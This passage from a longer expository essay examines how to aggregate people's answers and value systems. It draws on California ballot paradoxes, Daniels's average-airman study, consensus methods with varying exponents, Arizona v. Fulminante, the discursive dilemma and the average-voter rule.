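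Californian opinion has probably become more clustered since 1990. Kendall and Matsusaka (2025), in *The Common Good and Voter Polarization*, estimate that partisan polarisation on the state's propositions roughly doubled between 1986 and 2020. This clustering would increase the number of people who hold the whole winning set if one party won every question, but reduce it if each party won some. They also found that 74% of voters gave significant weight to the common good as well as to their own interests, so party alone doesn't determine their answers.

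### When one answer depends on another

What a person wants on one question often depends on what happens on the others, but Hamming distance treats each answer as independent. Brams and colleagues, for example, describe a voter who likes several bond issues but worries that passing all of them would damage the state's credit rating.

Suppose three voters each vote for two of three bonds, each leaving out a different one, and each considers passing all three the worst outcome. All three bonds then pass by two votes to one. The result differs from each voter's ballot on only one bond, yet every voter would have preferred any of the other seven combinations, including no bonds at all.

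Lacy and Niou (2000), in *A Problem with Referendums*, show that majority voting can produce such outcomes when people's preferences on one question depend on the results of others. They find that voting on the questions in sequence, or letting people trade votes, avoids an outcome that everyone ranks last. A value set that lists only a separate answer to each question omits these dependencies, and no measure of distance between the lists can recover them.

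### A majority that loses on most questions

In the paradox of multiple elections, the winning combination can be close to every voter's choices even though nobody voted for exactly that combination. In 1976, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described a different problem, in which most voters are on the losing side of most questions.

*Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2023) illustrates it with five voters and three measures. Three of the voters each want a different single measure, and the other two want all three. Every measure passes by three votes to two. This result exactly matches the views of two voters, so the nearest-member distance is 0. But the other three voters disagree with it on two of the three measures. They would reject the whole package in a final vote, and would prefer the opposite outcome, in which no measures pass.

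The package still has the smaller average distance, 1.2 compared with 1.8 for its opposite, because the two voters who want all three measures would lose on every one if the opposite passed. So most people can be closer to some other set than to the one with the smallest average distance.

Carl Wagner proved in 1983 that Anscombe's paradox can't occur if the average majority is at least three quarters. The paradox requires more than half the voters to disagree with more than half the results. More than a quarter of all the individual answers are then on the losing side, so the average majority is below three quarters.

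Many real questions are closer than that, but the paradox also requires the losing answers to be spread unevenly across people. In the imaginary population with 1,000 independent questions and 60% majorities, almost nobody would lose on more than 500. For most people to lose most of the time, a minority must win nearly everything, like the two voters who wanted all three measures, and so give a disproportionate share of the winning answers.

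The environmental propositions came close to this. Among the 1.38 million people who voted on all three, about 52% agreed with at least two of the results, and 48% disagreed with at least two. Most of that 48% had voted no on all three.

### What majority support costs

If most people would reject the majority set as a package, one could look for the nearest package that a majority would support. Fritsch and Wattenhofer (2022), in *The Price of Majority Support*, count a voter as supporting a package if they agree with it on at least as many questions as they disagree. Finding a supported package is easy, because if most people don't support one, they will support its opposite. Finding one close to the majority's answers is harder.

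They prove that some supported package always agrees with the majority on more than half of the questions, and that no better guarantee is possible. For 28 questions, the guaranteed number is 15. To see why it can't be higher, suppose 28 voters each want a different one of 28 measures and nothing else, while another 27 voters want all of them. Each measure passes by 28 votes to 27, so a package agrees with the majority only on the measures it includes. But a package with 16 or more measures goes against each of the first 28 voters on at least 15 questions, which is more than half, so a majority of voters oppose it.

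This is a worst case, and a small change to the majority set is often enough to win majority support. Fritsch and Wattenhofer give an example with nine voters and seven questions, in which five voters reject the majority set but changing one answer wins a majority. Changing an answer can also add little to the total distance when the majority is narrow, such as 28 people against 27. With three questions, some supported package always keeps at least five sixths of the agreement that the majority set achieves. With 999 questions, the share that can be guaranteed is somewhere between 69% and 79%.

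These guarantees treat all questions as equally important. In *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*, Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025) show that a similar guarantee holds when the questions have different weights, as long as everyone agrees on the weights. If even two groups weight the questions differently, every package that a majority would support can be very far from the majority's answers.

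Such differences in importance may matter more in California than the number of losses. In *Minorities and Direct Legislation*, Hajnal, Gerber and Louch (2002) used exit polls on 51 propositions between 1978 and 2000 to see which groups of voters tended to lose. Across all the propositions, most Latino, Asian American and African American voters were on the winning side. This average is good evidence that none of these groups lost most of the time, but it doesn't rule out Anscombe's paradox among individuals. The paradox occurs in the example with five voters even though 60% of the answers are on the winning side. Latino voters did lose regularly on the few propositions, less than 5% of the total, that explicitly targeted racial and ethnic minorities.

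## The average airman and the average value system

Many values are matters of degree, so a person can be close to a compromise or far from it. Bodily measurements also vary by degree, and they are much easier to check. Gilbert Daniels, a lieutenant at a US Air Force medical laboratory, used such measurements to warn engineers against designing equipment for a man of average size.

In *The "Average Man"?*, Daniels (1952) selected ten measurements that matter for clothing from a survey of 4,063 flying personnel. He counted a man as average on a measurement if it was within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean, a band that holds the middle 25 to 30% of men. For height, the band ran from about 174 to 178 cm. Daniels kept the men of average height, then those who also had an average chest, and so on.

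| Measurement | Average on this one | Average on all so far | Expected if measurements were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 1,055 | 1,055 | 1,055 |
| Chest | 1,023 | 302 | 266 |
| Sleeve length | 1,253 | 143 | 82 |
| Crotch height | 1,105 | 73 | 22 |
| Trunk | 1,093 | 28 | 6 |
| Hips | 1,113 | 12 | 1.6 |
| Neck | 1,713 | 6 | 0.7 |
| Waist | 990 | 3 | 0.2 |
| Thigh | 1,114 | 2 | 0.05 |
| Crotch length | 1,008 | 0 | 0.01 |

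The counts are Daniels's, and the last column is the product of the separate shares. No man was average on all ten measurements. Daniels also looked at 100 measurements of one of the last two men. Only 62 were in the middle 40% of the population, though a typical man would have about 40 in that range.

A close match on every measurement soon becomes rare as measurements are added, just as it does with items on a long ballot. The result is weaker evidence about how far the men were from the mean, because a man who was one centimetre outside a single band was excluded just like a man who was far outside all ten.

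The average is also not always the best compromise. A doorway of average height would make about half the men stoop, while one of 6 feet 1 inch would let 95% of them walk through upright. Any door taller than a man is acceptable to him, so the height that suits nearly everyone is well above the average and matches few men's own height.

### Distances from the mean

Suppose there are m independent traits, each with standard deviation s. On each trait, the average squared gap between a person and the mean is s². By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance across all the traits is the sum of the squared gaps, which averages ms², so a typical person is about s√m from the mean. The average squared distance between two people is 2ms², because both deviate from the mean, so they are about s√(2m) apart.

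The table gives these distances in units of s. Its last column also assumes that each trait follows a bell curve.

| Independent traits | Typical person to the mean | One person to another | Closest of 8 billion people to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 10 | 14.1 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 44.7 | about 27 |

With 1,000 traits, everyone is far from the mean, and even the closest person on Earth is only slightly nearer to it than a typical person. But, as with the yes/no questions, people are even further from each other, here by a factor of √2.

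### Correlated traits and opposed camps

Tall men tend to have long arms, so Daniels's measurements weren't independent. Two men were left after nine measurements, whereas the expected number would have been 0.05 if the measurements were independent. Six independent measurements would have eliminated about as many men, though this estimate is rough because only two men remained.

Correlation between traits makes people's distances from the mean more unequal, with more people close to it and more people very far from it. The average squared distance stays the same, because the squared gaps on each trait add up the same way whether or not the traits are correlated. If all the traits were perfectly correlated, everyone would be on a single line through the mean, and many people would be close to the mean.

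Mild correlation has much less effect. If each of 100 normally distributed traits had a correlation of 0.3 with every other, the closest of 8 billion people would be about 5 standard deviations from the mean, instead of the 5.9 for uncorrelated traits. Each trait still varies mostly on its own, so nobody is near the average on all 100 at once.

Traits can also be correlated because people are divided into camps. Suppose there are two equal camps, one averaging 2 units above the overall mean on each of ten traits and the other 2 units below. Within each camp, every trait has a standard deviation of 1. A typical person is then about 4.5 units from a member of their own camp, 7.1 from the overall mean and 13.4 from a member of the other camp. Almost no one is near the mean, and people are closer to others in their own camp than to a compromise at the mean.

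Whether this happens depends on how much of the variance (the squared standard deviation) is between groups. A person's average squared distance from the overall mean is the variance between groups plus the variance within them. Their average squared distance from a random member of their own group is twice the variance within groups. So the overall mean is further away than a fellow member when more than half of the total variance is between groups. We can look for this in surveys of values.

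### How widely values vary

The World Values Survey asks people in many countries the same questions. Leaving out demographics, *ACE-Align* (2026) sorts 239 questions from the survey's seventh wave by topic, with 44 on social values, norms and stereotypes, 23 on ethics, 12 on religion and 160 on other subjects. However, *Measuring the Machine* (2026) points out that some of the survey's questions are more about people's experience than their values. The number of independent value questions is smaller still, because answers to different questions tend to be correlated.

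Two axes account for about 71% of the variance between societies, according to *Measuring the Machine*. One runs from religion, authority and national pride to secular and rational attitudes, and the other runs from security and conformity to autonomy and tolerance. Societies' positions on these axes are stable, with correlations above 0.9 between successive waves.

These two dimensions describe differences between societies, so we can't conclude from them that people's values have only two dimensions. Averaging over a society cancels out much of the variation among its members. Suppose that 10% of the variance on each of two questions is between countries, that the country averages have a correlation of 1, and that the two answers are unrelated within each country. The correlation between individuals' answers is then only 0.1.

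People in the same country disagree a great deal. *DVMap* (2026) measured how evenly Americans' answers were spread using entropy, which was above 1.0 for nearly half of the questions. Entropy is highest when answers are evenly split, at about 1.1 for a question with three possible answers and 2.3 for one with ten, so 1.0 is close to an even split only in the first case.

Which characteristic best predicts a person's values depends partly on the values in question. In *DVMap*, religion, income or occupation predicted answers in some areas much better than country did. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) compared pairs of groups that differed in only one respect. Changing the country generally shifted the distribution of answers more than changing gender, age, education or income. Groups from different countries differed more than groups of different genders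 in roughly 92% of comparisons, and more than groups with different education in about 82%. These comparisons didn't include religion or occupation, so the two papers' results are compatible.

But country can matter more than gender or education and still account for little of the variation. *The economics of global personality diversity* (2025) measured how much of the variance in 30 personality facets, such as cheerfulness, was between countries rather than within them. For the median facet, it was 3.3%. If values varied in the same way, two people from the same country would be, on average, less than 2% closer to each other than two people from anywhere. Personality isn't the same as values, though, and there are reasons to expect larger national differences on a subject like religion.

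*Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024) includes figures from the European Values Study that let us check this. Across the twelve countries it lists, the share of people who call religion important in their lives ranges from 22% in Czechia to 94% in Georgia. If each country counts equally, about 15% of the variance in this answer is between countries, or about 4% without Georgia. Twelve countries and one question are a small sample, but both shares are far below half, the point above which the overall mean would be further from a person than a typical compatriot is.

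The same figures show that religion correlates with other views. In all twelve countries, non-religious people are more favourable than religious people to divorce and to the view that homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples. On the second question, the average gap is 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1. National differences can be larger. Religious Germans average 0.20 on the same question and non-religious Estonians −0.23, so someone's other views can't be inferred just from knowing that they are religious.

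### The exponent

Lera-Leri and colleagues also propose a way to combine value systems like these into one. Their method finds the position x that minimizes the sum of |x − xᵢ|ᵖ, where the xᵢ are people's positions and p is an exponent that somebody has to choose. Goertzel left the exponent open in his proposal. Suppose five people are at 0, 0, 1, 9 and 10.

| p | Compromise | Distance to nearest person | Total distance to all five | Distance to farthest person |
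|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 19 | 9 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 22 | 6 |
| 3 | about 4.45 | 3.45 | 22.45 | 5.55 |
| Very large | 5 | 4 | 23 | 5 |

As with the school-leaving ages, p = 1 gives the median, which someone holds, and p = 2 gives the mean, which nobody holds. As p grows, the largest gap outweighs all the others, and the compromise approaches the minimax result, the midpoint between the two extremes.

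So p = 1 favours the majority and large values of p favour the people furthest out. If the person at 10 moved to 100, the median would still be 1, but the mean would become 22 and the midpoint 50. People could therefore gain by exaggerating their positions when p is large. The number of people at each position also wouldn't affect the midpoint, since it depends only on the two extremes.

Abia, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding our common moral values*, call p = 1 utilitarian and an infinitely large p Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, who judged institutions by how they treat the worst-off. They suggest a large p when a vote might neglect a minority, such as people who need ramps instead of stairs. But people with unusual values aren't necessarily badly off. Abia and colleagues say that an organiser might prefer p = 1 to give little weight to a small group that only wants to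 wreck the process. The choice of exponent then depends on what the organiser thinks of the people with unusual values.

When people answer several questions, Lera-Leri and colleagues apply the exponent p to each answer separately, while Abia and colleagues apply it to each person's distance over all the answers. Suppose Dora is 10 units from the compromise on one question and agrees with it on the rest, while Emil is 5 units away on each of ten questions. If p is very large, Lera-Leri's formula gives priority to Dora because she has the largest single gap. Abia's formula gives priority to Emil if distance is the sum of the gaps, because his total is 50 and Dora's is 10.

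### Thirty-four countries

In their European example, Lera-Leri and colleagues combined the value systems of 34 countries. They described each country by two values, religiosity and permissiveness, which they relate to tradition and tolerance in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's model of values. A country's weight on religiosity is the share of its people who call religion important, and everyone else counts towards permissiveness. This is crude, since someone can be indifferent to religion and still disapprove of divorce. The researchers present it as a simplified illustration.

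The consensus weight on religiosity depends on the exponent and on whether larger countries count for more.

| p | Countries count equally | Countries count by population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| Limit of large p | 0.580 | 0.580 |

Above 0.5, religiosity comes first. When countries are weighted by population, the order of the two values therefore reverses between p = 2 and p = 3. As p approaches infinity, the populations stop mattering and the consensus approaches 0.58, the midpoint between Czechia at 0.22 and Georgia at 0.94.

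Of the twelve countries with published figures, Croatia is closest to the equally weighted mean across the weight on religiosity and the four judgments about divorce and parenthood. That doesn't mean that any person is close to it, because each country's value system is already an average. Croatia's 61% for religiosity describes the country as a whole and doesn't describe any individual there.

A single consensus may also be the wrong aim if countries form separate clusters. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) allows several agreements instead of one. Each participant has a tolerance, a limit on how far an agreement may be from their own value system. Two participants link if the distance between them is within both their tolerances. They then move towards each other, and drop the link if the gap becomes too wide. Each group that remains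 linked has its own agreement.

The European countries formed 11 groups when the tolerance was low and one when it was high. A middle setting gave two groups, one mostly Western European and the other mostly Eastern European but including Italy and Portugal. The average distance between two countries' judgments was 0.84 overall and 0.52 within these two groups.

This is only slight evidence of opposed camps. Cutting a single bell curve down the middle would reduce the average distance between people on the same side by about 41%, and here it fell by 38%. The distance between the countries' weights on religiosity fell by about half, which is a little more suggestive. The number of groups also depends on the tolerance, which Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues set from the distances between the value systems. They didn't ask people how far they were willing to move, so the groups show what would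 happen under an assumed tolerance.

### A Dutch energy consultation

Lera-Leri and colleagues ran a test on individuals using a 2020 consultation in Súdwest-Fryslân, a Dutch municipality. Participants divided 100 points among six energy policies, such as letting the municipality take the lead or letting residents generate their own power, and explained their choices in writing. Earlier researchers had estimated each participant's value system from the answers, and the consensus combined 795 of these value systems.

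A value system here has two parts. One is a grid of 30 entries that records which of five values (cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination) the participant considers relevant to each of the six policies. The other is a ranking of the five values.

The grid is there because people can use the same word for different things. In Abia and colleagues' example, two people both put security first, but one wants more people to own guns and the other wants strict gun control. An aggregate that puts security first matches both rankings, but its interpretation of security may match neither person's. Abia and colleagues suggest splitting such a value in two, or leaving it out of the consensus when interpretations differ too much. They also suggest measuring the distance between value systems by the actions they support, so that two people with different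 reasons for the same policy would count as close.

In the consultation, cost-effectiveness and nature tied for first when p was 1, and the other three values tied behind them. For p from 2 to 10, cost-effectiveness ranked ahead of nature. In the limit of large p, all five values tied at third, the middle rank.

That tie can't guide a choice between policies, because a ranking in which everything ties contains no priorities. Judged by distance, it still looks like a good compromise. The largest gap between a participant's position for a value and the consensus position fell from 3 places to 2, while the average gap rose by no more than 8%. Using a middle tolerance, Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues found eight groups in a slightly larger set of 876 participants. Becoming a major energy supplier ranked first among the policies in one group's agreement and last in another's.

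The consensus grids were even less informative. In the limit of large p, every entry was 0.5, because for each value and policy at least one participant saw a connection and at least one didn't. No participant could have given that grid, since individual entries had to be 0 or 1. With p = 2, each entry was the share of participants who saw that connection. The highest was 45.2%, for leadership and the policy of letting the municipality take the lead.

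No connection was made by a majority of participants, so setting p = 1 made all 30 entries zero. Based on the published shares, this empty grid differs from a participant's grid on 2.8 entries on average, while two participants' grids differ on about 4.3. The empty grid is close to people's grids mainly because most of their entries were also zero, and it omits every connection that anyone made.

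The two parts of the consensus also don't fit together. The method for estimating a participant's ranking scored each value by adding up the points for the policies it was relevant to, with further rules for breaking ties. On an empty grid, all five values would score zero and tie. Yet the p = 1 ranking put two values ahead of the rest, because the researchers had combined the rankings separately from the grids.

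## Arizona v. Fulminante and the choice between a compromise and a member

In the Dutch consultation, the two parts of the consensus didn't fit together because the researchers had aggregated each part separately. Courts can have the same problem when several judges must agree on both a result and the reasons for it. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991), nine justices answered three questions, and the majority answers to those questions led to a result that most of the justices would have rejected on their own reasoning. There were few questions and each justice was consistent, so the case mainly tests what coherence requires.

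### Three questions about a confession

In 1982, someone murdered Oreste Fulminante's 11-year-old stepdaughter in Arizona. Fulminante left the state and later served time in a federal prison in New York for a firearms offence. Another prisoner, Anthony Sarivola, was a paid FBI informant posing as an organised-crime figure. Sarivola said he knew other inmates were treating Fulminante roughly because of a rumour that he had killed a child, and offered to protect him in return for the truth. Fulminante then said he had killed her. Sarivola's future wife, Donna, said Fulminante also confessed to her after his release. An Arizona court heard both confessions, convicted him and sentenced him to death.

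Arizona's supreme court ordered a new trial without the prison confession, and the state appealed. The U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether the confession was coerced, whether harmless-error analysis applies to coerced confessions, and, if it does, whether admitting this one was harmless. Under that analysis, a conviction can stand despite a trial error if the state shows beyond a reasonable doubt that the error didn't contribute to it. Fulminante was entitled to a new trial if the confession was coerced and the error either couldn't count as harmless or wasn't harmless in fact.

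Justice White wrote for the five justices who found Fulminante's confession coerced. He called the question close but thought a credible threat of violence was enough. Chief Justice Rehnquist disagreed, because Fulminante had conceded before trial that he neither said he was afraid nor asked for protection.

Rehnquist wrote for the majority that harmless-error analysis applies to coerced confessions. He argued that a court can weigh a wrongly admitted confession against the other evidence, whereas a biased judge or the lack of a lawyer affects the whole trial. White replied that the ban on coerced confessions protects more than accuracy, since the state must prove its case without forcing the proof out of the accused.

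White again had the majority in holding that the error was not harmless. The prosecutor had admitted to the jury that the circumstantial evidence fell a little short of proof, and the jurors might not have believed Donna Sarivola without the first confession. Rehnquist thought that her more detailed account made this a classic case of harmless error.

The table shows the answers each justice gave or joined. The last column shows what follows from them.

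| Justices | Coerced? | Does harmless-error analysis apply? | Harmless here? | New trial? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, Marshall, Blackmun, Stevens | yes | no | no | yes |
| Scalia | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Kennedy | no | yes | no | no |
| Rehnquist, O'Connor | no | yes | yes | no |
| Souter | no | yes | no answer | no |
| Majority | yes, 5–4 | yes, 5–4 | no, 5–3 | no, 5–4 |

No justice held all three majority positions, just as no voter on the California ballot chose the whole winning combination. Scalia, Kennedy and the four justices in White's group each disagreed with the majority on one question, Rehnquist and O'Connor on two, and Souter on at least one. Here, though, the winning combination was only one answer away from the positions of at least six of the nine justices.

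The majority positions entitle Fulminante to a new trial, because the confession was coerced and the error wasn't harmless. If the justices had instead voted on the result, each following their own answers, he would have lost five to four.

Fulminante got the new trial because Kennedy voted for it, even though Kennedy thought the confession wasn't coerced. Kennedy noted that different majorities had formed on the three questions, and he accepted the majority's holding on coercion to give the Arizona court clear instructions in a capital case. White's group also accepted a holding they opposed when they considered whether the error was harmless, but they would have ordered a new trial either way. Kennedy's concession changed his vote on the new trial, so his acceptance range, at least as a judge, included an outcome contrary to the one his own answers supported.

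### The discursive dilemma

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had already described this kind of conflict. In their standard example, three judges must find a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
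| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two reasons for liability, and a different majority rejects liability. The court can vote on the reasons and accept what follows, or vote on the verdict and leave the reasons unsettled. Lawyers called this inconsistency the doctrinal paradox. *Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) uses the name "discursive dilemma" because the problem can affect any group that has to give reasons for its decisions.

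Voting on the reasons can even produce a decision that everyone opposes. In List and Pettit's example, three employees who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these claims and accepts the other two, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each claim passes by two votes to one, and a group that follows those majorities must make the sacrifice. This violates the Pareto condition, which requires the group to prefer whatever all its members prefer.

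Adopting any one employee's answers would also be coherent, and it would be closer to the employees' answers overall. It would give a total of 4 disagreements, whereas following the majority on each of the three claims gives 6, because the result differs from each employee's answers on one claim and on the conclusion.

### Why no similar rule avoids it

List and Pettit proved that the problem isn't specific to majority voting. Suppose a group must judge at least two separate claims, P and Q, as well as the combined claim "P and Q". They set three conditions on the rule for combining the members' judgments:

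- The rule works for any judgments the members might hold, provided that each member is consistent, has a view on every claim and accepts whatever follows from their views (universal domain).
- It makes no difference which member holds which view (anonymity).
- The group's answer on a claim depends only on who accepts that claim, and in the same way for every claim (systematicity).

Every rule that meets all three conditions will in some cases give the group judgments that are incomplete, inconsistent, or missing something that follows from them.

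To prove this, suppose one person accepts both P and Q, another accepts only P, and another accepts only Q. Then P, Q and "not both" have two supporters each. Under anonymity and systematicity, claims with equal support get the same answer, so the group must accept all three or none. Accepting all three would be inconsistent. If the group accepts none, it has rejected "not both", so it must accept "P and Q" to be complete. But P follows from "P and Q", and the group has rejected P.

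A larger odd-numbered group can consist of these three people plus pairs in which one person accepts both claims and the other rejects both. In an even-numbered group, half the members can accept "P and Q" while half reject it. The claim and its negation then have equal support, so the group must accept both or neither.

The theorem shows that every such rule fails for some possible group, but not how often this happens in practice. List and Pettit also concede that systematicity is a demanding condition. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, notes that other impossibility theorems soon superseded theirs.

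A group can escape the result by giving up one of its requirements. A court that votes on the reasons and derives the verdict gives up systematicity, since it treats the verdict differently from the reasons. The judges then have to agree on which claims are the reasons, and List and Pettit point out that one person's premise may be another's conclusion.

In *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, List (2002) proved that majority voting is also consistent if the members can be lined up so that, on every claim, all those who accept it are on one side of all those who reject it. With an odd number of members, the majority's views are then exactly those of the middle member, much as the median voter's favourite option wins on a single question in Black's theorem.

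The justices couldn't form such a line. White's group would have to be at one end, because they alone thought that harmless-error analysis didn't apply. Scalia would have to be next to them because he agreed with them that the confession was coerced, but so would Kennedy, who agreed with them that the error wasn't harmless. If Scalia had also thought that the error wasn't harmless, he would have been in the middle, and the majority positions would have been exactly his.

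A group can also leave some questions open. If there are k questions and the group accepts an answer only when more than (k − 1)/k of its members support it, its accepted answers can't conflict, because at least one member must hold all of them and that member is consistent. The threshold is two thirds for three questions and 96.4% for 28, the same figures that guaranteed a matching voter on the California ballot. None of the three majorities in Fulminante's case reached two thirds, so under this rule the Court would have left all three questions open.

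### The closest coherent set

Another option is to choose the coherent set with the smallest total distance to the members' sets. This too gives up systematicity, because the answer to one question can depend on the votes on others. In the case of the three judges, the incoherent majority set has a total of 3 disagreements with them. Three coherent sets tie for the next smallest total, 4, and each is held by one of the judges.

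In Fulminante's case, if the new trial counts as a fourth question and we leave out Souter's missing answer, the totals are as follows.

| Set of answers | Held by | Total disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| The majority on all four questions (incoherent) | nobody | 15 |
| Coerced, analysis applies, not harmless, new trial | nobody | 16 |
| Not coerced, analysis applies, not harmless, no new trial | Kennedy | 16 |
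| Coerced, analysis doesn't apply, not harmless, new trial | White's group | 17 |
| Coerced, analysis applies, harmless, no new trial | Scalia | 17 |
| Not coerced, analysis applies, harmless, no new trial | Rehnquist, O'Connor | 18 |

The Court's actual decision therefore ties with Kennedy's original view, under which the conviction stands. If Souter had said the error was harmless, Scalia's set would have tied with them. The result also depends on how much the verdict counts. Kennedy's set would have the smaller distance, 20 to 21, if the verdict counted twice, and the Court's decision would, 11 to 12, if it were left out. In a case like this, measuring distance still requires a choice between reasons and results, because setting the weights makes that choice.

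The closest coherent set may or may not be somebody's own, and other reasonable rules may disagree with it. Lang, Pigozzi and colleagues (2018), in *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules and their properties*, use an example with 17 voters and five claims, stated in symbols. In words, the claims could be these:

- A: the river is polluted and fishing should stop.
- B: the river is polluted and swimming should stop.
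- C: the factory broke its licence.
- D: the river is polluted and the factory broke its licence.
- E: the park should open later.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 voters | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 voters | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| 7 voters | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes (10) | yes (10) | yes (13) | no (11) | yes (10) |

The majority's answers are inconsistent, since D follows from A and C. The coherent set with the smallest total distance accepts all five claims, as six voters do. It has 36 disagreements with the voters, compared with 31 for the inconsistent set.

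Lang and colleagues also describe a rule that accepts the majority's answers in order of their support and skips any that would cause a contradiction. The rule accepts C and rejects D, so it has to reject A and B, but it can accept E. Nobody holds that set of answers. The set has 37 disagreements, only one more than the other result, but it agrees with the seven voters who think the river is clean instead of the six who accept everything. Two coherent compromises can therefore be almost equally close to the population but differ on three of five questions, including the one that matters most to the town.

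Finding the closest coherent set may also be impractical when there are many questions, because each added question doubles the number of possible sets. Endriss, Grandi and Porello proved in *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2012) that the general problem belongs to a class of problems that no known method always solves quickly.

### Returning a member's own answers

Endriss and Grandi suggest searching only among the ballots people actually cast. Their average-voter rule returns the whole ballot of the most representative member, whose answers have the smallest total distance to everyone else's. With n voters, there are at most n ballots to compare, however many questions there are.

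Selecting one member's full set of answers also guarantees coherence, because if everyone's answers satisfy a constraint, so do the selected member's. Endriss and Grandi report that only rules that always return some member's ballot stay coherent under every possible constraint.

To see why, suppose that a rule sometimes returns a set that nobody in the group holds. If we then impose a constraint that allows only the sets somebody in the group does hold, every member satisfies it but the rule's result doesn't. Choosing the closest coherent set isn't an exception, because the constraint must be specified in advance and the method chooses from a different list of candidates for each constraint.

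The guarantee is most useful when nobody can list all the constraints. A committee combining views on hundreds of moral questions might miss some contradictions, but any one member's views will be free of every contradiction that all the members have avoided. But if the chosen member is inconsistent, the group also adopts that member's contradictions.

Endriss and Grandi call these rules "generalised dictatorships". An ordinary dictatorship always outputs the view of one fixed person, but the average-voter rule treats everyone's ballot alike, and anyone's ballot can affect who is selected. In the town from the first section, the rule selects one of the 20 voters who want the pool and the bus station. If six of them joined the 10 who want the library and the bus station, it would select one of that group instead. This doesn't settle whether it is fair for one person's values to stand for everyone's.

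A fixed dictator can also be much further from the group. Suppose 99 people agree on everything and the dictator disagrees with them on everything. The dictator's answers have 99 times as many disagreements with the group as the majority's answers. The average-voter rule would select one of the 99. In the lecture slides *Voting as Selection of the Most Representative Voter*, Endriss (2014) describes ordinary dictatorships as the worst possible case for this reason.

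The average-voter rule avoids List and Pettit's theorem by giving up systematicity. It rejects the library even though 21 of the 41 voters want it. If those same 21 voters had wanted all three projects, it would have accepted all three, even though support for the library was unchanged. But it can't impose the sacrifice that all three employees opposed, because it returns one voter's ballot and every ballot rejects that sacrifice.

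For the town, the totals are:

| Outcome | Voters who hold it | Total disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| All three projects | 0 | 41 |
| Pool and bus station | 20 | 42 |
| Library and pool | 11 | 60 |
| Library and bus station | 10 | 62 |

If the town can afford all three projects, choosing the best member's answers instead of the compromise adds only one disagreement, an increase of about 2%, and gives an outcome that somebody actually supports. If the town can afford only two, the choice adds no disagreements, because the best member's answers are also the best affordable outcome.

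Kennedy is the most representative justice on all four questions, with 16 disagreements with the other justices. The rule would have returned his answers and let the conviction stand, although Kennedy chose not to insist on them. Without the verdict, he ties with White's group on the three legal questions, and that group wanted the opposite result. So even a rule that always returns a real person's views can depend on which questions someone lists.

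### At most twice the distance

The increase can be much larger than in the town, but it has a limit. Let c be the best available compromise and m the member closest to it, and write d(x, y) for the distance between two sets. For any person i, the distance from m to i can't be more than the distance from m to c plus the distance from c to i. This is the triangle inequality, which just means that a detour is never shorter than the direct route:

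d(m, i) ≤ d(m, c) + d(c, i)

Since m is the closest member to c, d(m, c) is no larger than d(c, i). Replacing it gives:

d(m, i) ≤ 2 d(c, i)

So m is at most twice as far from each person as the compromise is, and m's total distance from everyone is at most twice the compromise's. The most representative member has the smallest total of any member, so the same limit applies to that person. The proof works for any measure of distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, including straight-line distance between answers on a scale.

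The exact limit is slightly lower because m's distance from itself is zero. If T is the compromise's total distance to all n people, adding the first inequality over the other n − 1 people shows that m's total distance is at most T + (n − 2) d(m, c). Since m is the closest of the n people to c, d(m, c) is at most T/n, so m's total distance is at most 2(n − 1)/n times T.

The limit for choosing a member can't be lowered in general. If each of five voters wants a different project and nothing else, rejecting every project produces 5 disagreements in total, while adopting any voter's ballot produces 8. The ratio is 1.6, which is the limit for five people. For the ten people who each rejected a different principle, the ratio was 1.8, the limit for ten.

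The most representative member can do better when there are few questions. Endriss and Grandi show that, with q questions and more voters than questions, this member has at most 2(q − 1)/q times as many total disagreements with the group as the compromise does. That is at most a third more disagreements on three questions, but up to 93% more on 28.

### What the factor of two leaves open

The member can be within the limit without being close to the compromise. In the imaginary population with 1,000 independent questions and 60% majorities, the average person differs from the majority set on 400 answers. Among 8 billion people, the person closest to the majority set differs from it on about 300. She agrees with the average person on 60% of the 700 answers where she sides with the majority and on 40% of the other 300, so she differs from them on about 460. Her total distance from everyone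 is therefore only 15% higher than the majority set's.

The limit is also weak when people disagree a lot. If the compromise differs from the average person on 400 of the 1,000 questions, the limit allows a member who differs from the average person on 800. Answers chosen by tossing a coin would differ on only about 500. On yes/no questions, then, the limit of two guarantees more than a coin toss does only if the compromise differs from the average person on fewer than a quarter of the questions.

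The limit also doesn't protect minorities. Suppose that 51 people answer yes to all of twenty questions and 49 answer no to all of them. The best compromise is yes on every question, which is also how the most representative member answers. The ratio is 1, the best possible, but 49 people disagree with the outcome on every question. The limit compares the member with the compromise, and here the compromise is just as far from the minority.

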